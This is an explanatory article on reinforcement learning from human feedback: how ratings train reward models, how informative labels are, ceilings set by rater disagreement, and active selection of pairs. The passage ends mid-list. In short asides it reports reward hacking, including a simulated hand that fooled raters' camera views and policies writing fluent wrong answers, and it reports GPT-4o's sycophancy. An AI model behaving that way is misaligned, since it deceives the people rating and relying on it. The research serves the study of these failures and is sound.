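# Whether human feedback stays informative once a model can predict the raters

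## How human judgments train a model, and what makes a judgment informative

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula but people can recognize a good result. A rater is anyone who judges outputs for training or evaluation, either by comparing two answers or by approving, scoring or correcting a single one. Each recorded judgment is a label. Raters judge only a small part of what a system produces, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs raters will prefer, and use its predictions to train the system itself, which researchers call the policy.

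Most of the training signal in RLHF comes from a reward model's predictions of human judgments. As those predictions improve, the reason to keep paying raters becomes less clear. When the reward model can already predict which answer a rater will pick, another label sometimes adds nothing. Whether it does depends on how labels are used in training and what a label is supposed to be evidence of.

### The training loop

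Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the version that most later systems follow. They trained simulated robots and players of Atari games while hiding the true score from the learning algorithm. Their loop has four steps, which run side by side:

1. The current policy acts, and the software cuts its behavior into clips one or two seconds long.
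2. A contractor watches two clips and marks which is better, or that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.
4. The policy trains, by ordinary reinforcement learning, to maximize the reward that the reward model predicts. Its behavior changes, and the new behavior supplies new clips.

The method needed few labels. With 700, it nearly matched training on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. One robot learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in under an hour. Raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and the reward model supplied rewards for the rest.

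Labels were also cheap. A contractor answered the average query in three to five seconds, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost roughly $36 in minimum-wage labor, compared with $25 for computing. They concluded that economizing further on labels already brought diminishing returns. The calculation changes when the judgment takes expertise. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) asked nurse practitioners to assess edits to hospital discharge summaries, and 75 judgments took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each.

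For language models the clip becomes an answer to a prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: developers take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach a component that produces a single number, the reward. The policy then trains to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the predicted reward of answer y to prompt x, and the second term is a penalty that grows as the policy π drifts from a reference model π₀, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The penalty is there because the reward model has flaws, and a policy that trains hard enough against it will find them (over-optimization).

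### From comparisons to a reward

Raters supply choices, and the reward model has to output numbers. The bridge between them is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, close kin to the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / ( exp r(A) + exp r(B) ) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2.2 gives 90%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps. Comparisons alone therefore can't establish whether an answer is good, only how it compares with others. In statistical terms, as Liu and colleagues point out, pairwise data identify only reward differences.

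To fit the rewards, training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −log P(the answer that the rater chose)

summed over the dataset. A choice that the model gave 99% costs almost nothing, and a choice that it gave 1% costs a lot. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two rewards together, and threw out pairs that the rater could not compare.

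The loss also determines how much each label changes the reward model. A label moves the gap between two rewards in proportion to the probability that the model had assigned to the opposite choice. Suppose the model predicts a 99% chance that a rater picks A over B. A rater who picks A raises the gap by 0.01 units, and a rater who picks B lowers it by 0.99. Over many raters, the average change is the share who actually pick A minus the predicted share. When the two shares match, further labels on that pair cancel out on average. This suggests that whether predictable labels are wasted depends on whether the model predicts the right frequency, not just the more likely choice.

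Frequencies are hard to learn from single labels, though. Most datasets hold one judgment per pair, and the loss treats that judgment as if the rater would always make it. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that a target probability of 1 is reachable only at an infinite reward gap, so fitting tends toward overconfidence, and that a marginal preference looks the same in the data as an overwhelming one. Christiano and colleagues countered overconfidence in two ways. They adjusted a penalty on large parameters according to how well the model fit held-out data. They also assumed that raters answer at random one time in ten, because people keep making slips however large the difference is, and this assumption caps every predicted probability at 95%.

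### Approvals and corrections

Outside a labeling project, people rarely compare two answers. Instead, they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or they edit the draft. Both kinds of feedback can train a model, but each requires an extra assumption.

An approval has no partner to be better than, so the training method has to supply a bar for it to clear. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes two methods for doing this, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). The BCO loss is

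−log σ( r − δ ) for an approved output, and −log σ( δ − r ) for a disapproved one

where δ is the bar, or reference point. Neither method needs a separate reward model. The reward r is implicit: it measures how much more probable the policy makes the output than the frozen reference model does. Training thus makes approved outputs more likely and disapproved ones less likely, relative to δ. The estimate of δ matters, and taking it from whatever batch of examples happens to be at hand can bias the result.

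KTO borrows from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people feel losses and gains unequally. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a desirable output the value λ₁ σ( β(r − z) ) and an undesirable one the value λ₂ σ( β(z − r) ). Here r is the output's implicit reward, z is the bar, and β sets how steep the curve is. The separate weights λ₁ and λ₂ let developers rebalance a dataset in which one kind of label is scarce. If a rater disapproves of an output with a very high implicit reward, BCO in effect treats the label as important information and pushes the model strongly away from that output. KTO hardly pushes at all, because its S-curve is flat at both ends, so it in effect treats the label as a probable mistake.

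Approvals also convey less when disapprovals are rare. If users approve 19 of every 20 answers, a label carries at most 0.29 bits on average, where a bit is the information in a fair coin flip. About three quarters of that information comes from the disapprovals.

A correction contains more, since the person has written out what they wanted. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, show that one edit, from draft y to revision y′, can enter training in three ways:

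- As a target. The policy trains to produce y′ given the same prompt, by maximizing log π(y′ | x).
- As a comparison. The person changed y into y′, so y′ beats y, and the pair goes into a Bradley-Terry loss.
- As a cost. The number of changes between y and y′ measures how deficient the draft was, and a model learns to predict that number. An untouched draft costs zero.

Each method depends on a different assumption about the editor. Treating y′ as a target assumes that the revision is close to ideal, but a busy person may have fixed only the worst sentence. The comparison assumes only that the edit improved the text. Misra and colleagues prove that the three methods have different trade-offs, depending on the users and the data. They get better results by training a policy with each method, then using an algorithm to choose among the policies based on how much users still edit. They tested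 this on two tasks with simulated users, so the results are better evidence for the reasoning behind the approach than for the size of its benefit.

Real editors add things that the model could not have known, which none of the three uses allows for. Jeong and colleagues, several of them at the medical documentation company Abridge, examined 30,000 de-identified patient encounters in which clinicians had revised AI-drafted notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition that nothing in the model's input supports, such as a recent lab result that the clinician had seen elsewhere. Such an addition may well be correct, but it is a harmful training target because a model can match it only by inventing information. Because real edits are not public, their training experiments used edits that a language model simulated on public hospital records. Training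 on the unfiltered edits brought the drafts closer to what clinicians write but also increased unsupported content. Filtering out the unsupported edits and those that reflected personal style kept much of the improvement and largely avoided that increase.

One formula covers comparisons, corrections and some stranger kinds of feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats each as a choice from a set of options:

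P(choice c) = exp( β r(c) ) / Σ exp( β r(c′) )

The sum runs over everything that the person could have done instead, and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. It also covers switching a robot off, where the person chooses the robot standing still over the robot carrying on. However, the formula depends on assuming the right set of options. That assumption failed for the clinicians, who chose among notes that drew on everything they knew, while the model's options were limited to what was in its input.

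### What a label is evidence of

Suppose a rater compares two answers about the dose of a common drug and picks the more confident one. Her click is excellent evidence of her verdict, meaning what she chose at the time under those instructions. It is weaker evidence of her considered preference, the choice she would make after looking up the drug and thinking it over. It may be even weaker evidence of the truth, which here is whether the dose is right. A reward model trained on her labels learns to predict her verdicts. Whether it also predicts her considered preferences or the truth depends on how closely her verdicts match them.

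What people rate as good can differ greatly from what is good. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a policy can exploit any such difference because reward models are trained on human approval. They cite a study in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They also describe a simulated robotic hand whose raters saw only flat images of it. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of reaching for the object, because the two movements looked the same in the images.

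A thumbs-up given in the moment records a user's verdict and almost nothing else. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported OpenAI's statement that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and had made several other changes at the same time, so the thumbs data may be only part of the cause.

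Which of the three a label should be evidence of depends on why developers are asking. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons. Raters may stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have a kind of authority, as a representative panel whose decision settles the matter, so that there is no independent right answer for them to miss. Published systems differ in their approach. OpenAI's InstructGPT team said it was aligning the model to its own preferences, and it screened raters for agreement with its researchers. An Anthropic team let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement.

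These choices determine what counts as noise. Suppose seven of ten raters pick A from a pair. If they were asked which answer gets the dose right, some of them made a mistake, and taking the majority is defensible. But if they were asked which joke the public would find offensive, the 70% is the finding, and a majority vote discards that information. Coyne adds that rater agreement is a sensible quality check in the first kind of case and a misleading one in the second.

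A label can be hard to predict for two reasons. Rater noise is the variation from slips, moods and differences of taste that remains however well anyone models the raters. Model uncertainty is what the reward model has not yet learned about raters' preferences, and more labels can reduce it. The boundary between the two depends on the setup. Coyne notes that instructions to judge whether outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leave raters unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words, and suspects that this partly explains the low agreement that many projects report. Some apparent noise comes from raters answering different questions, and clearer instructions would remove it but more labels would not.

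### If the model can predict the label, what does the label add?

The standard answer comes from the theory of experimental design, and it is a quantity called expected information gain: how much a label should reduce model uncertainty on average. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, put it in a form that is easy to compute. Instead of a single reward model, keep several candidates that all fit the labels so far. For a pair of outputs, each candidate predicts the probability that the rater picks A. Then

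gain = H( average prediction ) − average of H( each candidate's prediction )

where H is entropy, the unpredictability of a yes-or-no outcome in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The first term is everything that is unpredictable about the label. The subtracted term is the part that would stay unpredictable even if someone revealed which candidate was right, which is to say rater noise. What remains is model uncertainty. With two equally credible candidates the numbers run as follows:

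| Predictions of the two candidates | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| 60% and 40% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 bits |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99% and 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The top row can also be checked by measuring how much the label reduces doubt about which candidate is right. Before the label, the two candidates are equally likely to be right, which is one bit of doubt. The rater picks A, so the candidate that gave A a 90% chance is now nine times as likely to be right as the other. A 90-to-10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the label has removed 0.53 bits of doubt. The two calculations always agree, and Houlsby and colleagues rely on this because measuring the unpredictability of a yes-or-no label is far easier than measuring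 doubt over millions of model parameters.

A second rater on the same pair would add another 0.21 bits. Each further rater would add less, and the total cannot exceed the initial one bit of uncertainty.

The label for the pair at 50% and 50% is unpredictable, but it teaches nothing, because both candidates give it the same probability and either outcome leaves them exactly as credible as before. Predictability is therefore not quite the right test of whether a label is informative. A simpler rule, asking raters wherever the average prediction is nearest to 50%, cannot distinguish the first three rows. Houlsby and colleagues note that such rules have failed this way in classification tasks, repeatedly choosing the noisiest cases.

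For preferences, they model each output as having a hidden value that the rater perceives with random error, and apply the same subtraction. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) uses the formula to choose which clips of an agent's behavior to show people, alongside a cruder method that picks pairs on which an ensemble of models disagrees. Christiano and colleagues had used a version of the cruder method with three reward models. It made results worse on some tasks, and they wrote that the expected value of the information would be a better criterion.

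### When the candidates agree and are wrong

The method can fail badly in the case shown in the last row of the table. Both candidates predict 99%, so the computed gain is zero, and a program that uses this formula to choose pairs for raters will never choose this one. The formula uses only the candidates' predictions, so the gain would be zero even if both were wrong about what raters actually do.

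Suppose that raters actually choose A 70% of the time. The candidates' predictions imply an average loss of 0.08 bits per label, but the actual average is 0.70 × 0.014 + 0.30 × 6.64, or 2.00 bits. Of that, 0.88 bits is the entropy of a 70-30 split, which no reward model could eliminate. The other 1.12 bits is excess loss from predicting 99% when the correct figure was 70%. A label whose expected information gain was computed as zero therefore reveals, on average, more than a bit of error. That is about twice the expected gain of the best row in the table, but the comparison is loose because excess loss measures how wrong a prediction is, while information gain measures how much uncertainty falls.

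Both figures can be right. With only those two candidates, the labels provide no information. The two candidates assign the same probability as each other to every label, so after a thousand labels they are still equally credible, though both are wrong. Adding a third candidate that predicts 70%, with a 1% chance of being correct, raises the expected gain from zero to about 0.01 bits. Almost any selection rule would still skip the pair being labeled. Yet if raters do behave as the third candidate predicts, each label shifts the odds toward it by 1.12 bits on average, and about six labels are enough to make it as probable as the other two combined.

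Real reward models are also easier to correct than the one in this toy case. They learn by small adjustments to many parameters, and labels on this pair would push the reward gap down in proportion to the difference between 70% and 99%. Training on those labels would fix the mistake, but the selection rule keeps the pair from being labeled.

There are good reasons to expect this situation in practice. Single labels drive predictions toward certainty, as we saw with the Bradley-Terry loss. The candidates in an ensemble usually share an architecture and most of their data, so they can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the raters. Casper and colleagues warn that active learning with neural networks depends on confidence measures that can be unreliable. Assuming that 10% of answers are random helps a little, because it caps the prediction at 95% and cuts the excess loss in the example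 from 1.12 bits to 0.47, but the computed gain stays at zero. The problem shows up in a sample of labels chosen without using the formula.

### Bits and usefulness

Even when computed correctly, information gain measures only how much a model learns from a label, which may have little to do with whether what it learns matters. Houlsby and colleagues contrast their approach with the decision-theoretic one, which measures how much the resulting decisions will improve. They concede that performance is the ultimate goal for most learners, but they prefer to measure information in bits because the decision-theoretic figure often takes a great deal of computation and because developers may not know in advance what decisions the model will face.

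A label can carry information without improving the policy's answer. Suppose the policy has to give answer A or answer B, and there are two equally likely reward models. One scores A 2.2 points above B and the other scores B 2.2 points above A, so they predict that a rater will prefer A with probability 90% and 10%. The policy gives the better answer half the time without a label and 90% of the time with one. If there is also an answer C that both models score five points above either A or B, a policy that picks the highest score gives C with or without the label. The label then doesn't help on this prompt, although it still carries 0.53 bits about which reward model is right.

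A label comparing A and B can still matter for two reasons. First, the penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps the policy from settling entirely on one answer, so it still produces A and B occasionally, and their order matters slightly. Second, reward models generalize, so the label may reveal that raters dislike long answers, which could change what the policy does on thousands of other prompts. Houlsby and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a version of the formula that counts only information about the parameters of interest and averages over the rest, but someone still has to choose those parameters.

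The unknown in the formula can also be whether an answer is correct, rather than a parameter of the reward model. The formula then gives the number of bits that a label carries about correctness. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and a rater approves 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the incorrect ones. Each label then carries 0.09 bits about correctness. If the policy learns to write wrong answers so fluently that the rater approves 90% of those as well, this drops to zero. No number of her labels can then separate the right answers from the wrong ones, even though she is as careful as before and a reward model can predict her approval rate to the percentage point.

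## Measuring how well a model predicts its raters

A feedback program can measure how predictable its raters are with a few thousand extra labels. It needs to measure how often the reward model predicts a rater's choice and estimate how often the best possible model could. The first number means little without the second, because a reward model that predicts 72% of choices may have a lot left to learn or almost nothing, depending on how much the raters disagree with one another.

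### Running the test

1. Hold out whole prompts, with all their comparisons. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and nine answers yield 36 overlapping comparisons. If some of these stay in the training data, the test is too easy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, also reports keeping each customer's prompts entirely on one side of the split.
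2. Hold out some raters too. Accuracy on strangers' labels shows whether the model has learned preferences that people share or the habits of one group.
3. Have several raters judge the same held-out pairs without seeing each other's answers. This gives the rate of human agreement.
4. Days later, show each rater some of those pairs again, with the two answers in the opposite order. This gives the rate at which people agree with themselves.
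5. Score the model's predictions for accuracy, the share of labels that went to the answer it favored, and for calibration, which asks whether the answers that it gives an 80% chance win 80% of the time.

The sample has to be fairly large. With 1,000 labels and a measured accuracy near 73%, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the true accuracy could easily be two or three points higher or lower.

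### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Take one pair of answers, and let q be the share of raters who pick the more popular one. Two random raters agree if both pick it or both reject it, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². A model with no information about who will answer can't do better than name the popular answer, which is right with probability q. If raters agree 73% of the time and every pair has the same split, then

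q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73, so q = ( 1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1) ) / 2 ≈ 0.84

The ceiling is higher than the agreement rate because the ideal model always gives the majority answer and people sometimes don't. A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge.

But 84% is the highest the ceiling on accuracy can be. Raters would also agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, because they would agree on half of the split pairs by chance (46 + 27 = 73). The ceiling would then be 73% as well. Real datasets fall between these two cases, so an agreement rate of 73% puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%.

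Majority votes help narrow the range. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study in which labelers compared pairs of summaries, single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers did so 77% of the time. If all the disagreement came from pairs that split labelers evenly, voting would not have raised agreement. If every pair split them in the same proportion, voting would have raised it to 78%. The observed 77% is close to the second case, which suggests a ceiling of around 80% or a little more. This inference assumes that the researchers judged as the labelers did. The 77% also covers only the pairs that enough labelers rated.

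The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Raters answer independently. If they confer, or lean on the same AI assistant, agreement rises and so does the apparent ceiling, though the labels are no better.
- The raters who set the ceiling come from the same pool as those whose labels test the model, and they judge the same mix of pairs. Agreement in the summarization project ran from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85%.
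- There are two options. Allowing ties changes the formula.
- The test uses individual labels. A model that predicts the majority vote of a large panel could approach 100%, so its accuracy on majority votes says little when set beside the agreement between two individuals.

### Published figures

InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The team divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the labelers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%, so most of what they had learned carried over to new people. Whether 72.4% left room for improvement is unclear, because the highest achievable accuracy could have been anywhere from 73% to 84%.

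*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early figures for LLM judges. In the study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to 80 questions, and GPT-4 judged the same comparisons. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The 85% is below the 89% that the formula allows, though some readers took it as a sign that the judge had surpassed its raters. Both figures leave out ties, including any comparison where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers, which removes many close calls. With ties included, the two rates were 66% and 63%. The choice of which models to compare mattered even more, with GPT-4's agreement with people rising from 70% when the two models were well matched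 to nearly 100% when one was far stronger.

More recently, in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. The smaller model, with 86 million parameters, reached about 67% accuracy. Even an ideal model might not get past 75%, because Anthropic's researchers and raters had agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

| Data | Human agreement | Range for the ceiling | Model accuracy |
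|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% | 73–84% | 72.4% |
| MT-Bench, first question, no ties (Zheng and colleagues) | 81% | 81–89% | 85% |
| HH-RLHF (Wu) | 63% | 63–75% | about 67% |

Giving each answer a single score may further limit reward models. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, A must lead C by two. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested this rule on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, and found loops of comparisons that violate it by more than chance would produce. No set of scores can reproduce those votes exactly. An LLM judge that reads both answers together doesn't have this restriction. However, Xing scored whole language models, whose win rates average over many prompts, so the result is weaker evidence about single answers.

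### Calibration

Two models can have the same accuracy and differ greatly in what they have learned. In the earlier example, raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Suppose one model picks the popular answer wherever there is one, but gives its pick a 73% chance on every pair. Another gives the popular answer a 100% chance on the unanimous pairs and each answer a 50% chance on the others. Both are right 73% of the time, and both are calibrated overall, but only the second model's predictions distinguish the pairs raters agree on from the pairs that split them. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better, and it is 0.197 for the first model and 0.135 for the second.

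The most direct test compares predicted shares with actual shares on pairs that many people have judged. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) used estimated shares instead. They asked three annotators to guess how many of ten people would prefer each answer in 150 pairs, then compared the average guesses with a popular reward model's predictions. The correlation was 0.80 for questions with one correct answer and 0.57 for questions with several, and the predictions missed the estimated share by an average of 16 and 26 percentage points, respectively. The model did worse on the second kind, which are matters of taste, where the share of people who prefer each answer is most of what there is to learn. The sample was small, though, and the comparison relied on three people's guesses instead of actual votes.

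*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. It contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes by 6,120 people on answers from 20 models. It measures a reward model's accuracy on votes that were not ties, whether the reward model ranks the 20 models as the voters do, and how well its confidence matches that ranking. A reward model can do well on the ranking with mediocre accuracy, because random errors cancel over thousands of votes. Each conversation has only one voter, so we can't tell from the votes alone how close a reward model is to the ceiling.

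### Predicting one person

The ceiling described so far applies to a model that has no information about which rater is choosing. Suppose seven of ten raters always prefer the shorter answer and three always prefer the longer one. Such a model is right 70% of the time at best, while a model that has each rater's name and past choices could be right every time.

The repeated items from step 4 show how much a model could gain from knowing each rater's name. If people repeat their own choice 90% of the time, the same formula puts the ceiling for predicting a named person between 90% and 95%. Where two different people agree only 73% of the time, knowing the name raises the ceiling by at least six points. If people also repeat their own choice only 73% of the time, names add nothing, because all the disagreement is rater noise. Repeats can overstate how consistent raters are, however, since someone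 who remembers a pair may give the same answer again.

All the published accuracy figures above are for anonymous raters. InstructGPT's reward model received a prompt and an answer but not the labeler's identity, so the drop from 72.4% to 69.6% measures how much accuracy falls on a new group of labelers, not how well a model could predict one member of that group. Chatbot Arena's votes would be of little use for predicting individuals either, since people in Frick and colleagues' sample cast an average of 2.6 votes each.

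People also differ in how well they tell options apart. In a dataset of perceptual judgments, Xing found that evaluators' sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold. If the least sensitive person picks the better option 57% of the time, the most sensitive person would pick it 86% of the time for the same gap. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) account for this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* by multiplying the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by s, the rater's reliability. The model estimates s from context such as the rater's age or expertise. The method also produces a confidence interval for the reward gap, so a developer can see whether there is enough data to conclude that one response scores higher than another.

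For any two raters with positive s, this model favors the same answer and only its confidence differs. Reliability scores can therefore improve calibration without making the model better at guessing which answer a person will pick. To predict two careful people with different tastes, a model needs a separate reward for each person and enough labels from each to learn it.

### Reading a learning curve

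A learning curve plots accuracy on held-out labels against the number of training labels, which should be on a logarithmic scale. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the HH-RLHF dataset, reports that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of dataset size, so each doubling adds about the same amount. On an ordinary scale, such a curve can look flat while accuracy is still rising.

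The amount of data at which accuracy stops improving varies widely between datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites one dataset on which each doubling added about 1.1% to accuracy up to 65,000 comparisons, and another on which accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million. Its own tests covered four datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. More data did not always help on RewardBench, a benchmark of tasks outside the training data, and sometimes made performance worse.

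Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found diminishing returns from RLHF in the policy's performance, not the reward model's. When they trained a policy on more than 200,000 prompts, its scores on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly and then leveled off, although the predicted reward kept rising. Those prompts carried no new human labels, so the result is little evidence of whether more labels would have helped.

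Hou and colleagues found that their reward model kept improving as they gave it more data. They used 11,000 mathematics questions, varied the number of questions and the number of solutions per question, and tested how well the model picked the best of several solutions. Its performance improved nearly linearly as they added questions, and adding questions helped more than adding the same number of solutions to old questions. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so disagreement over taste did not limit how accurate the model could become.

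Later work suggests that matters of taste behave differently. *WorldPM* (2025) used 15 million preferences from public forums to train models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. More data and larger models steadily improved the detection of deceptive answers, and the larger models began to improve on questions with definite answers. Performance on subjective preferences showed no trend with either data or model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the gains from optimizing against the reward model followed the square root of the logarithm of that number. That quantity grows by only 40% over this range, though it continues to grow beyond it. The labels came from a larger reward model, so the experiment shows that returns diminish even without human raters.

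When a curve flattens on a logarithmic scale, the cause may be the ceiling, redundant data or a reward model too weak to learn more. Some further experiments can tell them apart:

- Train a larger reward model on the same labels. If accuracy rises, the smaller one was too weak. On a benchmark of general chat, Hou and colleagues got better policies from a 9-billion-parameter reward model than from one with 32 billion, and suspected that the larger one had fitted noise in the preference data.
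- Collect a batch of labels on new kinds of prompts and an equally large batch on familiar ones. If only the new prompts help, the old data had become redundant.
- Compare predicted shares with actual shares on pairs that ten or more people have judged. A reward model that has reached the ceiling should get the shares right. Accuracy within the range for the ceiling isn't enough, because that range can be 11 points wide.

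People may still have something to teach a model that has reached the ceiling, because the ceiling depends on how they judge. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard because the answers are equally good from pairs that are hard because the difference is hard to see. If the log odds of a rater's choice equal the true difference in value times the rater's attention, then a difference of 0.4 with full attention and a difference of 4 with a tenth of the attention both produce a 60–40 split, and no one can tell from the labels alone which case it is. Halving attention also quadruples the number of labels needed to establish which answer is better. Giving raters more time or better tools can therefore help where collecting more labels under the old conditions would not.

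### What accuracy can miss

Wu ran two experiments on how faulty labels go unnoticed. The first used a method from psychology called choice blindness. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. On four of the pairs, Wu asked them to justify their choice but showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had selected it. They objected in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

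Not all of the other 91% accepted the swap. In 69 cases the justification described the answer the person had picked, and in 71 it was too vague to classify. Only 42 justifications, 21% of the total, drew on the substituted answer. The page also displayed one answer at a time, which made a swap easier to miss than on a platform that shows both together. Wu also did not test whether people would make the same choice again, so 91% is not an estimate of rater noise. The result is evidence against quality control that relies on raters to spot errors in their recorded choices.

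Wu also told 15 LLM judges that they had chosen the opposite answer. Nine almost always corrected the error, but some relied on their own earlier explanation to do it. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when its explanation was included and 51.7% of the time when it was not.

The second experiment reversed a random share of the HH-RLHF training labels and left the test labels unchanged. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points, and with 30% reversed it fell by 4.5. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for one with 2 billion parameters.

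Accuracy is insensitive here because random label errors can shrink a majority without reversing it. If 90% of raters prefer A and a fault reverses 30% of labels at random, 66% of the recorded labels still favor A. With enough data, the model should still pick A, so its accuracy would not fall. However, its predicted probability for A would drop from 90% to 66%, and the reward gap from 2.2 to about 0.7. A calibration test on clean labels would detect this change.

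A working program may not have clean labels, because its test data come from the same faulty process. The ceiling doesn't help either, because the errors lower it too. Reversing 10% of labels at random would cut measured agreement between raters from 73% to 65% and the upper limit of the ceiling from 84% to 77%, so a less accurate model could look as close to its limit as before. Errors on this scale do happen. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Fixing it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

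Mixing in pairs with an obvious right answer would expose random label reversals, since nearly every label on those pairs should be correct. It would be less useful for detecting errors on close calls, which did more damage in Wu's experiment. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the resulting model disagreed with the clean one on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed labels were on the 30% with the largest gaps.

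High accuracy on human choices also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy or recognize a correct answer. Frick and colleagues included a separate test in which each pair contained one verifiably correct answer and one incorrect one, so a perfect score was possible however much raters disagree. The best reward model or LLM judge chose correctly 69% of the time on average, and none exceeded 63% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also trained language models against several reward models and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena for people to compare. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models that did worse in these comparisons.

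## Choosing which outputs people should judge

A policy can generate far more answers than people can compare, so every feedback program has to choose which ones its raters see. The simplest method is random selection. Active learning instead uses the reward model to find the pairs whose labels should improve it most. The usual way is to keep several versions of the reward model and ask a person to judge the pair on which the versions' predictions differ most. Reported reductions in the number of labels needed range from none to more than tenfold.

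### Selecting by disagreement

Christiano and colleagues trained each of their three reward models on its own random resample of the labels. The software drew about ten times as many pairs of clips as it would show to raters. Each model predicted the rater's choice for every pair, and the software sent raters the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. Variance approximates expected information gain and takes less computation. It is 0.16 for predictions of 90% and 10%, 0.01 for 60% and 40%, and zero for identical predictions.

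On some tasks, this selection gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. The test used 700 labels on the robotics tasks and usually 5,500 on the Atari games. The labels came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score, so human error and differences of taste can't explain the result. Three models may be too few to measure disagreement well, or the clips they disagreed on may have been unusual and revealed little about ordinary behavior, but the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

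### A hundred reward models

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a version of Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters, that had not yet been through RLHF. They had 200,000 training prompts on writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects, and collected one label per prompt. Their selection method works as follows:

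1. The current policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. One hundred versions of the reward model each predict the rater's choice for every pair.
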